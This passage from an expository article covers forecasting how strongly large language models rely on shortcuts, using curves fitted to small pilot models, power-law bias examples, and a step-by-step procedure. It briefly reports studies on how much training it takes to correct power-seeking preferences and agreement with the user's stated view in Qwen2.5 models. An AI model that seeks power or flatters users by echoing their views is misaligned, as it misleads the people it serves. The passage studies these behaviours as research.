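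The researchers compared a 1-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same amounts of the same text. They fitted a curve from the small model's rBridge score to the large model's accuracy on six benchmarks, then tested it on checkpoints left out of the fit. The average error was 1.3 to 1.5 points. Even accuracy measured on models 7 to 13 times as large as the small one was a worse predictor.

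This backtest needed some checkpoints of the large model to fit the curve, so it did not forecast a model that had not yet been trained. Two other experiments were closer to what a developer needs. In the first, a curve fitted on one pretraining dataset predicted the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another, with small errors. In the second, models with fewer than 100 million parameters helped rank 25 datasets by how well a 1.2-billion-parameter model would do. The rankings put about 81% of pairs of datasets in the right order.

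Koh and colleagues did not test shortcuts. How well a small pilot model predicts reasoning that leads to the right answer could show early progress on the core task, but not how strongly the model relies on the shortcut. For each example where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, a developer could write one explanation that reaches the right answer and one that follows the shortcut, then track how well the pilot models predict each. Someone would have to test this method on larger models before relying on it.

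### Why mixed trends bias forecasts

Good pilots and a good measure can still give a biased forecast if the measure combines several trends. Suppose a model makes two kinds of error, and the total number of errors per 10,000 questions is

errors = 100n^0.2 + n

where n is size relative to the smallest pilot. A developer trains pilots at n = 1 and n = 10 and fits a single power law to the total.

| n | Slowly growing errors | Fast-growing errors | True total | Forecast |
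|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 158 | 10 | 168 | 168 |
| 100 | 251 | 100 | 351 | 281 |
| 1,000 | 398 | 1,000 | 1,398 | 469 |

At n = 1,000 the forecast is about a third of the true value. The fast-growing errors make up only 1% of the total in the smallest pilot, so they hardly affect the fit, but they make up 72% of the total in the largest model.

Canale proved that this bias occurs in sums of power laws. It affects the forecast for every model larger than the biggest pilot, and adding more pilots within the same range does not remove it.

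A third pilot at n = 100 would reveal the problem, because the true total of 351 is well above the forecast of 281. But it would not be enough to correct the forecast, because other sums of two power laws fit the three totals as exactly as the true formula does. If the faster exponent is 0.8 instead of 1, the forecast at n = 1,000 is about 1,135, and if it is 1.2, about 1,811. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, explain that fits of several power laws are unstable over a narrow range of sizes because the curves look so similar there. Small measurement errors can then cause large forecasting errors. Their more stable fitting method had an average error of about 6% on held-out results from Pythia models, but it predicted loss, which usually follows a steadier trend than shortcut reliance.

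Canale's result has exceptions, because a fit to small models can predict too many errors if one kind of error levels off or disappears in larger models. Growing shortcut reliance must eventually level off, since a model cannot follow a shortcut on more than 100% of examples. The result therefore applies best while each kind of error is still rare.

Canale also ran two preregistered studies, with the analysis fixed in advance. They measured how much training it takes to correct a behavior. This differs from how strongly a model shows the behavior, since a model could rely heavily on a shortcut that a few training examples would remove.

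Canale's first study reanalyzed experiments in which researchers had trained Pythia classifiers to resist attacks that used deliberately misleading inputs. The compute needed to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. When Canale left the largest size out of the fit, the 95% prediction range included the compute needed at that size. A fit to only the four smallest sizes gave an exponent of 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which was too wide to show whether the compute needed rose or fell with size.

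The second study used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05). The exponent was 0.48 for correcting stated preferences, such as seeking power, and 0.89 for correcting agreement with the user's stated view. The last result is the most relevant because a user's view can act as a shortcut, but it was too uncertain for Canale to say whether the compute needed grew more slowly than model size.

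### A procedure for forecasting shortcut reliance

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who knows which shortcut to look for:

1. **Build two tests.** Use a conflict test where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and a matched test where it gives the right one. Record the probabilities of both answers as well as accuracy. If possible, also measure how often the answer changes when the cue is removed.
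2. **Train pilots that match the planned model.** Use the same data and training method, and tune each size separately. Canale recommends at least five sizes that span a factor of 100. Leave out models that cannot do the task when the shortcut is absent, but do not leave out a model for scoring badly on the conflict test.
3. **Repeat each size with several random seeds.** Report the individual results as well as the average, since some runs may learn the rule while others learn the shortcut.
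4. **Hold out the largest pilot.** Choose the curves before looking at its result, fit them to the smaller pilots and record how far each one misses. The held-out model should be much larger than the others, because a test at twice the size says little about a forecast at 50 times the size.
5. **Fit rival curve shapes.** Include at least a steady trend, one that levels off and one that can change direction. Fit separate shortcuts separately.
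6. **State a range before training the large model.** It should cover the differences between seeds, the errors on the held-out pilot and the disagreement between curves that predicted that pilot reasonably well. If those curves disagree about whether reliance will rise or fall, the pilots do not support a forecast of the direction.

Canale calculates that, with five model sizes spread evenly over a factor of 100, the result at each size must be accurate to about 11% to determine an exponent to within 0.1. Even then, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes a forecast by a factor of 1.26 for each tenfold increase in size.

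The earlier results on contextual entrainment show how rival curves can help. For the pull of false statements in the largest Cerebras-GPT model, the power law predicted 1.56 and the true value was 2.30. A curve that levels off immediately after the largest pilot model predicts 2.46, so the true value fell between the two predictions. This is only an illustration, because it is easy to choose a suitable second curve once the result is known.

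Researchers have used parts of this procedure on shortcuts, but most of the careful backtests concern other behavior.

| Check | Use on shortcuts | Use on other behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict tests across model sizes | Yes, including the Inverse Scaling Prize and contextual entrainment | Does not apply |
| Many seeds at each size | Yes, in small models that turned statements into questions | Yes, in small models that added numbers |
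| Larger models held out of the fit | Only the recalculation for contextual entrainment | Yes, by Ruan and colleagues, Krajewski and colleagues, and Canale |
| Rival curves scored on larger models | No example found | Yes, by Krajewski and colleagues |
| Forecast published before testing new models | No example found | Yes, by Ruan and colleagues |

The PaLM results on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks are the closest to an independent test of whether a shortcut trend continues in larger models, but they did not include a check of a numerical forecast.
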